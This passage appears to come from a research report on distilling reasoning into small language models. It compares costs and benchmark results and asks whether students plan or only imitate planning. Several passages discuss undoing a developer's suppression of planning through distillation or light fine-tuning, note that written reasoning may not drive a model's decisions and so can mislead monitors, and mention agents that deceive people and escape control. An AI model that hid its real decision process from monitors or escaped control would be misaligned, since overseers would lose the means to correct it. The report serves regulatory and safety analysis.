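The student closed 86% of the gap between the chat model and R1 on AIME, 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on GPQA Diamond. The chat model is only an approximate baseline, since DeepSeek started from the version without chat training. The AIME figure is also uncertain, because a later comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues gives the same student 58.3%, which would mean that it closed 60% of the gap. AIME has only 30 problems, so the two scores differ by about four problems. Muennighoff and colleagues note that small numerical differences between software set-ups can lead a model to a different answer after thousands of identical tokens.

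*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the 32- and 70-billion-parameter students outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and coding. On AIME 2024, where o1-mini scored 70.0%, whether the 32-billion-parameter student did better depends on which of its two scores is used, 72.6% or 58.3%.

DeepSeek also tried to train a small reasoning model without a teacher. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind several research projects, it tried both distilling its 800,000 examples and running the same kind of large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model. In the reinforcement learning run, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. Both that paper and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) report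 that the distilled models did better.

One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that already occur. DeepSeek thinks its large base model was trained on enough mathematics and code to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could pick out. A smaller model might produce fewer of them, while distillation gives the student a correct solution in every training example. But DeepSeek compared the methods at only one model size and with one training recipe, so its test doesn't rule out reinforcement learning for small models.

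### A thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how few examples would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a trace for each one. Failed requests and formatting problems cut the pool to 51,581. They took 384 questions directly from sources they trusted. To choose the rest, they ran two ordinary Qwen models on each question and dropped any that either model could solve, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long traces, until they had 1,000 questions covering 50 subjects.

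They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples for 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% (8 problems) to 50.0% (15 problems), compared with 60.0% for Gemini. They then raised the score to 56.7% without further training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software inserted the word "Wait" instead, which often led the model to recheck its work.

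The team graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 examples as having correct answers. It deliberately kept the wrong ones because it wanted to pass on the process of reasoning rather than correct solutions. The choice of questions mattered much more than whether the answers were correct. A student trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7% on AIME, and one trained on examples chosen only for variety scored 26.7%, no better than before training. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, though the uncertainty range for the difference from the selected 1,000 ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a similar levelling-off in a seven-billion-parameter student that could already reason. That student scored 46.7% after 800 examples and 52.5% after 1,000, with no real gain beyond that.

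A week later, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 well-chosen questions. The new student scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, up from 26.7% for the first one. That was about the same as the 49.6% scored by DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which was trained on 800,000 traces.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning only activated a latent ability. The student's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text, had already included large amounts of reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the experiment.

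*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) gives more direct evidence from smaller models. It compares the problems a four-billion-parameter model solves in one attempt after distillation with those it could solve in at least one of several attempts before distillation. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the distilled model fell 10 to 19 points short, depending on the training route. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from solving more reliably the problems that the model already solved occasionally. But on one route, distillation also brought 10 more of the 30 problems in AIME 2026 within the model's reach when it had several attempts.

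### The small models of 2026

Student models have since become much smaller and better. In January 2026, *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* introduced DASD-4B-Thinking, a distilled model with four billion parameters, and claimed the best results for its size.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, trained on 1,000 Gemini traces | 32 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
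| s1.1, trained on 1,000 R1 traces | 32 | 50.0 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen student | 32 | 49.6 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek's Llama student | 70 | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| R1 | 671 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4 | 81.3 | 65.8 |
| DASD-4B-Thinking | 4 | 83.3 | 68.4 |

With less than 1% of R1's parameters, DASD-4B-Thinking beat it by 13 points on AIME 2025 and came within about three points of it on GPQA Diamond. The new recipe explains only a small part of the AIME result, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, had already scored 81.3%. Most of the year's progress by small models in mathematics therefore came from other sources, including better starting models. DASD-4B-Thinking could also write up to 102,400 tokens per problem on AIME, while DeepSeek capped R1's answers at 32,768. The 2025 exam had also been public for almost a year, so problems or discussions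 of them could have entered a model's training data.

Teacher models have since grown. *CoTranslator* (October 2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, as its main teacher and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, as a second. Its students have four to eight billion. Kimi K3's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can read its reasoning in full, even if other companies hide their own models' traces.

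### What a run costs

The s1 run used 16 H100 processors for 26 minutes, or about 7 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). DeepSeek assumes a rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour for the H800, a similar chip. At that price, the s1 run cost about 14 dollars, and at twice that price it would cost less than 30.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
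| Training s1 on 1,000 selected examples | 7 | $14 |
| Training the same model on all 59,000 | 394 | $788 |
| Writing DeepSeek's supervised training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Further training that produced R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 examples, the size of DeepSeek's set, would take about 5,400 GPU-hours, or $11,000, if the cost per example were the same as in the 59,000-example run. This estimate is rough because the cost also depends on the number of passes through the data and the length of the traces.

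The 14 dollars don't include the cost of choosing the examples, and the team had to produce 59,000 traces to find its 1,000. DeepSeek used about 6 GPU-hours per thousand examples to produce its data, so if Gemini's traces took as much compute, all 59,000 took about 370 GPU-hours. Running two Qwen models on each question and grading their answers would add to that. Other projects discard far more. Light-R1, for example, reduced 100 million raw question-and-answer pairs to 70,000 traces, according to *Concise Reasoning, Big Gains* (2025).

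Training runs that don't become the final model also cost money. To show that its selection worked, the s1 team trained on three other sets of 1,000 examples and on the full pool, which would take about 415 GPU-hours beyond the final run. Adding this to the estimated cost of the traces gives a total of about 1,600 dollars before salaries, more than a hundred times the cost of the final run. DeepSeek's table similarly leaves out the company's first trials of its methods, which used other processors and a model of about 30 billion parameters.

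The largest costs left out of distillation estimates are those of training the teacher and pretraining the student. By DeepSeek's accounting, training R1 and R1-Zero and creating the data cost $294,000, but only because DeepSeek already had a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The dataset used to distil the students was about 3,400 times smaller. A company that distils from someone else's model needs both a teacher and a pretrained student, but doesn't pay to train either.

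Distilling reasoning isn't always the best use of computing. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) point out that reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary training answers, so a developer could use the same computing to train a larger model on short answers. They compared the two choices by having one teacher answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. Training on reasoning gave the best accuracy for the computing used only on open-ended tasks, and only for students with at least seven billion parameters. Even in those cases, mixing 25 to 50% reasoning data with short answers gave most of the benefit with much less computing.

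### Where small students fail

A strong teacher can be a bad one for a small student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each student learned the problems once from long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and once from short solutions by an ordinary model of the same size. The average scores of the Qwen2.5 students on five mathematics tests were:

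| Student's parameters (billions) | Trained on long traces (%) | Trained on short solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The advantage reverses between three and seven billion parameters for the Qwen students, and between three and eight billion for the Llama students. Teacher size had a similar effect. The smallest student scored higher with a three-billion-parameter teacher than with a 72-billion-parameter one (20.4% against 16.9%), while the seven-billion-parameter student scored higher with the larger teacher (48.9% against 42.3%). The three-billion-parameter Qwen student got its worst result, 33.5%, from traces written by DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student.

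These scores compare two kinds of training, so they don't show that long traces made any student worse than it was before training. But in September 2025, other researchers found that training Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, directly on a stronger model's traces lowered its average score on reasoning tests by 20.5%. Traces adapted to the student raised it by 4.9%.

Li and colleagues' test settings may also have exaggerated the gap. They allowed each student 16,000 tokens per answer and had it always choose the most probable next token. DeepSeek found that this way of choosing tokens makes models with long outputs repeat themselves more, so it used some randomness in its tests. A student that repeats itself until it runs out of tokens is marked wrong even on a problem it could otherwise have solved.

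In *Solving Without Stopping*, a four-billion-parameter student initially scored 15.7% on a test where guessing would score about 25%, and 46% of its answers ran out of space before it finished. On-policy distillation raised its score to 39.7%, compared with the teacher's 49.9%. The student also learned to finish more of its answers, and only 12.5% still ran out of space. Distillation improved two smaller students too, but neither ended above chance on that test.

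Carefully selecting traces can help small students. Li and colleagues found that mixing one part long traces with four parts short solutions raised the three-billion-parameter Qwen student to 45.9%, better than either kind alone. *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) trained a model of the same size on 1,000 traces of Knights and Knaves, a logic game in which the solver works out who is lying. The paper reports strong gains on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, which the training traces did not cover.

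### Why a better teacher can do harm

Li and colleagues suspect that long traces hurt small students partly because the students lack the necessary knowledge. A student with 1.5 billion parameters that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces than the general-purpose version of the same size. A step justified "by the tangent rule" helps only a student that knows the rule. DeepSeek's choice of students is consistent with this, since its two smallest Qwen students, with 1.5 and seven billion parameters, started from the mathematics versions, while the larger ones started from general models. For a restriction on planning, this means that a student that already knows the rules of a task may be much easier to teach than one that has to learn both the rules and how to search.

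Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, based on the order of learning, in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*. They argue that a strong reasoning model has, in effect, absorbed its own reasoning, so it can solve hard problems with little writing. Weaker models lack this ability and fail when they have to rely on their own reasoning. Long traces are too complicated for them to learn from, and short answers leave out too much. Jiang, Lu and colleagues therefore train the student to solve problems internally before training it to write out its reasoning, and they report that this clearly beats single-stage training on difficult mathematics. If they are right, a small student needs some internal competence before it can use written reasoning, even though a network with few layers can in theory do a great deal in writing.

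The third explanation is style. Li and colleagues found that the tokens whose probability changed most after training were mostly words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". *Hint Tuning* reports that a model learned much better from its own traces than from R1's, although R1 was the stronger model. It argues that a stronger model uses different notation, levels of abstraction and step sizes, so the student has to learn a new way of writing while learning to solve the problems.

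In 2026, researchers tested the effect of style more directly by training students on another model's answers to everyday chat requests and then giving them mathematics problems. The students mostly kept their scores on a multiple-choice test that they could answer in one token, but some became much worse at problems that need long reasoning. Qwen models lost ability even when they learned from a better teacher, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

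The researchers think that the students picked up the other model's writing style and then had to reason in a style they had never practised. Several checks support this. Training on lists of numbers from the other model, which have almost no style, did much less harm, although the lists were harder for the students to predict. When the researchers labelled half the training examples as the student's own style and half as the other model's, the damage appeared only when the test prompt asked for the other model's style. A little further training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of the ability, which suggests that the first round of training had suppressed it without erasing it. The experiment isolates the harm from a change in style because the chat answers could teach the students little about mathematics. In reasoning distillation, the student also trains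 on worked solutions, so the net effect depends on whether it gains more from those than it loses to the new style.

### How large and how capable the student must be

In 2025, general-purpose students learning mathematics began to benefit from a strong model's long traces once they had somewhere between three and seven billion parameters. Boizard and colleagues, who compared costs as well as scores, put the threshold at the upper end of that range. Specialised students can be smaller, and specialisation probably helped DeepSeek's student with 1.5 billion parameters. By 2026, a student with four billion parameters could score 83% on AIME 2025, so the minimum has fallen as starting models have improved. Below three billion, the evidence mostly favours short solutions or traces adapted to the student.

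The apparent effect of a student model's size may partly reflect its pretraining data. The larger models in these experiments also had more general knowledge, and most had been pretrained on a great deal of reasoning. DeepSeek says its base model's training text contained many mathematical and programming solutions, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It didn't add those answers deliberately, so any developer who trains on ordinary web pages may pick up similar material.

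This limits what we can infer from the 14-dollar run about a model whose developer withheld planning. If Muennighoff and colleagues are right that their examples activated an existing ability, the low price depended on the student already having it. A student whose pretraining left out such reasoning would have less to activate, and none of these experiments started with one. Such a student might need many more than 1,000 examples, or it might first need the knowledge that Li and colleagues found missing in the smallest models, which would push the cost of copying closer to the cost of pretraining.

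## Does the student learn to plan, or to write as if it were planning?

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored close to its teacher on a mathematics exam, but that doesn't show that it learned to plan. It might have learned to imitate a planner's text, along with enough good habits to score well on familiar kinds of problems. The evidence so far suggests that students do learn a procedure that works, but much better in familiar settings than in unfamiliar ones.

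### The imitation objection

This doubt predates reasoning models. In early 2023, developers trained many small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

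The same models did no better on tests of factual knowledge and programming than before the training, and sometimes did worse. They had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. When the researchers asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitator wrote an opening paragraph and a list of differences, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong.

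Imitation worked far better for a narrow skill than for broad ability. An imitator trained on 6,000 examples that ChatGPT wrote in the style of one factual test came close to ChatGPT's score on that test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what broad imitation can achieve, and that developers would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation data.

### What reasoning traces changed

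The 2023 imitation models were trained mostly on ChatGPT's finished answers, which didn't show how ChatGPT had produced them. A reasoning trace also includes the intermediate steps, many of which are small enough for the student to carry out itself. Base models also improved between 2023 and 2025, so traces can't be the only reason for the better results.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of R1's traces and raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 56.7%. (Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% for the same model before this training, a difference of three problems.) Training it instead on about 4,600 traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, raised its score to 40.0%, while training it on conventional short solutions lowered its score to 13.3%. The short solutions came from a different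 source, which may explain part of the gap.

The team got similar results when it changed fewer than 5% of the model's parameters. Earlier work had found that such small updates do badly when a task requires new knowledge, so the team suggests that the student learns a way of organising its reasoning but few new facts.

The 2023 conclusion about base models still seems to hold. The trained student did about as well as the untrained model when the untrained model had 2 to 16 attempts at each problem and a checker that knew the answers picked the best. Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10% of an olympiad test even with eight attempts, and it gained little from training on traces. As in *Solving Without Stopping*, distillation seems to have helped most with answers the student could already find occasionally.

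### Damaging the traces on purpose

Li, Cao and colleagues then tested which part of a trace the student learns from. They took 4,618 correct mathematics traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in different ways, and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version. Each score in the table is an average over four mathematics tests. Training on undamaged traces raised the student's score from 56.7% to 66.3%, and the last column gives the share of that improvement that remained with damaged traces.

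| Training examples | Average score (%) | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 | – |
| Correct traces | 66.3 | 100% |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1 | 67% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 | 78% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | 55% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | none |
| All keywords such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 | 66% |
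| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 | 58% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | none |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5 | none |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 | none |

The team concludes that the content of individual steps matters little and that their logical order matters a great deal. The claim about order is well supported, but the one about content is somewhat overstated, since wrong answers reduced the student's improvement by a third. However, three AIME problems account for most of that loss, so it could be noise.

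A student model that trains on statements like "1 + 1 = 3" and still gets better at mathematics must already know how to add. It seems to learn from the traces when to check a result, when to give up on an approach, and how one step should follow from the last, all of which a planner also needs.

The same experiment also produced students that only wrote as if they were reasoning. After training on shuffled traces, one student began more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Another student, trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, used such words 45 times as often as the original model but scored three points lower. Using these words is therefore not evidence that a model is reflecting. But students trained on intact traces must have learned more than vocabulary, because they improved a lot and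 shuffling the traces eliminated that improvement.

All four tests were in mathematics, so the experiment shows that students learn a procedure for mathematics. A more direct test is needed to determine whether that procedure includes planning.

### Distilled students on planning puzzles

Blocksworld is a standard planning puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack) and two restrictions: the player can hold only one block at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top of it. A careless early move can bury a block needed later.

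The words "pick up" and "stack" are common in text, so a model might solve Blocksworld puzzles partly through association. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the names, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and a block that sits on another "craves" it. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that this removes the verbal clues and tests whether the model can recover the underlying structure.

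Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave 300 puzzles with four blocks to several models, including two of DeepSeek's students:

| Model | Blocksworld (%) | Mystery Blocksworld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, without reasoning training | 38 | 0 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 81 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B, trained by reinforcement learning | 96 | 35 |
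| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, without reasoning training | 40 | 2 |
| DeepSeek's Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 66 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1, a large general model | 92 | 18 |

If QwQ-32B stands in for an unrestricted model of the same size, distillation restored 74% of the Qwen student's missing performance on the ordinary puzzles, but only 23% on the disguised ones. Both students did worse on the disguised puzzles than GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model. Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't test the students' teacher, R1. They cite earlier work in which reasoning models, including R1, scored 20 to 30% on disguised puzzles, so the students probably fell well short of R1 too.

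The same Qwen student had closed at least 60% of the gap to R1 on AIME 2024. Most distillation studies rely on mathematics and programming scores, which are therefore only a proxy for planning ability and can overstate it.

It's harder to know whether the students failed because they lacked a method for working from unfamiliar rules or because they stopped too soon. QwQ-32B usually needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised puzzle, while the Qwen student wrote 8,500 on average. The traces it had trained on were even shorter, and few of them came from logic problems. A student trained on longer traces from disguised puzzles might do much better.

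These students also date from January 2025, and non-distilled models have since improved a lot on such tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without outside help, solved an average of about 97% of problems across four planning sets, including Mystery Blocksworld and a disguised delivery problem. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. A student distilled from one of these newer models might gain some of that ability.

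### What the written text does inside the network

To examine how QwQ-32B solves the disguised puzzles, Kharlapenko and colleagues also wrote 14 further disguises and recorded the model's internal representation of each action. As the model wrote about a puzzle, its representation of "attack" grew more like its representations of the words that meant "pick up" in the other disguises. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens.

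To check whether the change mattered, the researchers took representations from late in successful traces and inserted them early in new ones. Accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. Writing about the puzzle therefore seems to help the network work out what the strange words mean.

When QwQ's base model was given QwQ's traces, its representations adapted in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. The base model could therefore already adapt, and reasoning training mainly taught it to write the long text that uses this ability. If this also holds for other models, distillation supplies exactly what a model lacks when its developer leaves out reasoning training.

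### Four-in-a-row and the use of look-ahead

A model might write out a search and then ignore it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, looked for this in a game where two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4×9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. They ran 1,404 games among 27 models and settings, and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning traces were available, which gave 9,696 traces, one for each turn. GPT-5 then converted each trace into a search tree, which lists the moves the player considered, the replies it expected, and so on. On 140 traces that a person also converted, GPT-5's trees were 96% similar to the human ones.

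Models that searched more won more games. But they looked only 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting each player's move separately, while earlier research estimated 4 to 6 for people playing the same game. The number of first moves a model considered (breadth) predicted its win rate, and adding how far ahead it looked (depth) did not improve the prediction. This comparison isn't very strong on its own, because it has only 14 entries and breadth and depth rose together.

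They then asked which way of using the search tree best predicted the moves that the models actually made. One formula gives every position *s* in the tree a value:

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ *R*(*s*)

Here *h*(*s*) is how good the position looks at a glance, based on features such as how many threats each side has, and *R*(*s*) is the value of the best continuation for whoever moves next. γ ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much the continuations count. When γ is 0, the player ignores everything after its own next move, and the researchers call such a player myopic. When γ is 1, it relies entirely on looking ahead.

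Suppose move A leads to a position that looks worth 5, but the opponent's best reply would bring it down to −2. Move B leads to one that looks worth 3 and would fall only to 2. A myopic player picks A and a player who looks ahead picks B, with the choice switching when γ, the weight on looking ahead, passes one third. For all 13 models with enough data, the best-fitting γ was close to zero. When the myopic and full look-ahead formulas disagreed, only the myopic one was right 1,236 times, and only the look-ahead one was right 512 times. In the 81-sequence puzzle, a player who always takes the move that lands closest to 11 is myopic in the same way.

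The researchers also edited the traces of three models and had each model choose again. Removing the final statement of the decision almost never changed the move. Also removing everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32%, 39% and 60% of cases for the three models, so the written reasoning influenced the choice. But when the researchers restored only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the models changed their decisions less than 5% of the time, and restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference.

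This is good evidence that the models wrote more look-ahead than they used, though the conclusion in a paragraph that names only the chosen move could still come from the deeper analysis. A myopic player in this sense still considers its opponent, because the glance already counts the opponent's threats. Chen and colleagues note that they studied only one game and that their figures for people come from a different method. They suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if a model predicts them badly.

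None of the 14 was a small distilled student, but one was a later version of R1. A student trained on traces like these would be imitating deep look-ahead followed by a choice that hardly depends on it.

### Tic-tac-toe and false descriptions of the board

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, chose tic-tac-toe because it has only 5,478 reachable positions, and a program can compute the best moves in each. They used reinforcement learning to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. (They also tried supervised fine-tuning, but those models just repeated the prompt.) The strongest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose a best move 8.0% of the time before training and 75.6% after. It did almost as well on new positions as on those it had trained on, so it hadn't simply memorised them. It also drew all 16 full games against a fast commercial model.

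Other results look less like reasoning. When Nagar and Tan drew the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in sentences, accuracy fell to 50.3%. They also rotated and mirrored positions, which changes nothing about the game. Where there was only one best move, the model picked the matching move about 60% of the time, while a player that used this symmetry would always have picked it.

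Nagar and Tan then trained small classifiers to read facts about the position from the network's internal numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 1.00 for whose turn it was, both before and after the model's training. For the strategic situation, such as whether the player had to block, they scored 0.69 before and 0.68 after, even though the model's play had improved enormously. The researchers conclude that training taught the model to make more use of information already explicit in the prompt.

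They took these readings at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the readings would have missed any planning the model did in its text. The paper acknowledges this and makes no claims about larger models or other kinds of reinforcement learning.

The text does contain plans. In one of two examples, the model is playing O and writes that if it takes a certain square, X will have to block in the centre, so it can force a win. But X already occupies the centre, and O can't win. Nagar and Tan count the move as optimal, although both of O's legal moves lose at once, so either would have counted. In the other example, the model describes a board with two O's and one empty square, when there was one O and six empty squares, and then chooses a best move. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but they show that a model can write a conditional plan while getting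 the position wrong.

### Tests that would separate planning from imitation

The most useful tests change something that a planner could adapt to and an imitator could not.

Disguising the puzzle is the easiest test to apply, but its results can be misleading. QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on which words replaced the originals. It did badly when the new words suggested another coherent activity, such as gardening, so those low scores might reflect distraction more than an inability to plan. When the researchers used random strings, the model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and solved it in about 2,000 tokens, which suggests that a disguised version was in its training data. Using new disguises for each test would help avoid this problem.

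A second test uses plans longer than any in training. *Search, Fail, Recover* built a set of 9,132 Blocksworld tasks whose solutions take 3 to 39 actions. Its test tasks have the same mix of lengths as the full set, which is normal practice but means that a student that only imitates is tested on familiar lengths. Researchers could instead train a student on tasks of up to 16 actions and test it on the longer ones. A student that has learned to search in writing should get worse gradually as errors accumulate, while one that relies on familiar patterns should fail on plans only slightly longer than those in training. A student that runs out of room to write would also fail suddenly, so testers would need to check for that.

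Changing the rules is a harder test for a student that only imitates. If the third move in the number puzzle subtracts 1 instead of 3, the old answer (double, subtract, double, subtract) gives 17 instead of 11. The new way to reach 11 is to add 4 twice and subtract 1 twice, in any order. A student that has learned good first moves for the old rules will still start by doubling, while one that works through the rules in its prompt will find the new solution.

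Looking inside the network can help explain a result, but only if researchers also intervene. In the tic-tac-toe study, classifiers could perfectly separate legal boards from impossible ones, yet the model played on both in the same way, so it wasn't using that information. Researchers can test whether something affects the answer by inserting representations, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did, or by deleting paragraphs, as Chen and colleagues did. Neither team tested a distilled student this way, so the most direct evidence about the students is still their scores of 8% and 10% on disguised puzzles.

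### Does the distinction matter to a regulator?

One view is that the difference doesn't matter for regulation. A model that copies a planner's moves well enough to break into a computer network does the same damage as one that plans the break-in, and regulators can measure performance far more easily than they can identify the process behind it. Nagar and Tan needed a completely solved game to look for strategy inside a very small model, and they still couldn't rule out planning in its text. Exempting models that only imitate would also let any developer claim the exemption. And narrow imitation takes little data, as the 6,000 examples from 2023 showed, so an exemption would protect models trained for one dangerous skill.

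The opposing view is that the difference between planning and imitating planning matters because of what the restriction is for. Cohen and his co-authors aim their proposed ban at agents that could deceive people and escape their control over a long period. That would involve many situations unlike anything in training, which is where imitators do worst. A regulator that judged DeepSeek's Qwen student by its 81% on ordinary Blocksworld would greatly overestimate how well it copes with unfamiliar problems, and might restrict many harmless models for the same reason. The difference also matters for learned optimization, because a model that doesn't search can't direct a search toward a mistaken goal. It matters for oversight too, since Chen and colleagues warn that if a model's written search doesn't drive its decisions, people who monitor only the text may miss what does.

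Performance seems the better standard for deciding whether someone has undone a restriction, as long as the tests include disguised tasks, longer plans and changed rules. These tests would catch most of the difference that matters on the second view, without requiring proof of what happens inside the network. They wouldn't establish whether a model has learned to search in pursuit of its own goal, so a regulator mainly concerned with learned optimization would still need evidence about the model's internals.

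The students' low scores on disguised puzzles may not be a lasting limit. QwQ-32B solved about a third of such puzzles in the same tests, and newer models solve nearly all. If students learn from the newer models' traces, a regulator would have to repeat the tests with each new generation of teachers.

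## Can fine-tuning bring back an ability that training has suppressed?

Fine-tuning can usually restore an ability that a model had before its developer suppressed it, often with very little training. In the main experiments, a single worked example was often enough to bring back most of a hidden skill in programming or mathematics. Reinforcement learning was less reliable. But the researchers had made sure that the models already had these skills, and none of the skills was planning as such. The results therefore apply much better to a model that learned to plan and then stopped doing so than to one that never learned.

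### Why a little training can be enough

A developer can suppress a model's ability to solve the 81-sequence puzzle with extra training that only changes which of two behaviours the model uses when it sees a puzzle. This training doesn't have to destroy the model's arithmetic or search.

If a small set of weights controls whether a model uses a skill or suppresses it, a slight change to those weights makes every token of a correct solution more probable at once, so a few examples can get the model to use the skill again. A model without the skill has to learn the arithmetic and the search first, which takes many more examples.

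In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) measured how small a change to the weights can still produce a reasoning model. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the 1,000 R1 traces that Muennighoff and colleagues had used for their second student. The weights in each layer form large grids of numbers, and full fine-tuning can change every number separately. Ward and colleagues limited the change in each grid to a pattern described by two short lists, one for the rows and one for the columns. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, this leaves 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

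Each of these changes measures how strongly the input matches one pattern and adds another fixed pattern to the output in proportion to that match. The 448 changes together had less than 0.03% as many adjustable numbers as the model has weights.

| Test | Before training (%) | Detectors only (%) | All weights trained (%) | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, problems without figures | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
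| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

Some detectors responded mainly to the word "Wait", and others to mathematical symbols. This fits the idea that most of the ability was latent, but doesn't prove it. Even 0.03% of 32 billion parameters is almost ten million, enough to store a fair amount of new material. Ward and colleagues studied only one model, mostly on mathematics, and their attempts to change its behaviour by turning up individual detectors were inconclusive.

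### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its untrained version

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested more directly whether the base model already has the parts it needs to reason. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking an intermediate result or backing out of an approach. For each kind, they looked for a direction, a list of numbers that makes the base model write that kind of sentence when added to its internal state.

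They then built a hybrid, in which the untrained model wrote the text while the reasoning model processed the same text. When their predictions for the next token differed, the reasoning model's internal state determined which direction to add. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the reasoning model, training mostly taught the model when to use abilities it already had.

The table shows how much of the difference between the untrained model and the reasoning model each hybrid recovered. A negative figure means the hybrid did worse than the untrained model.

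| Reasoning model | Parameters (billions) | School arithmetic (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Other competition problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's students, trained by distillation | 1.5 | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| | 8 | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| | 14 | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| | 32 | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| | 1.5 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
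| | 7 | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| | 32 | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| QwQ-32B, trained by both | 32 | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

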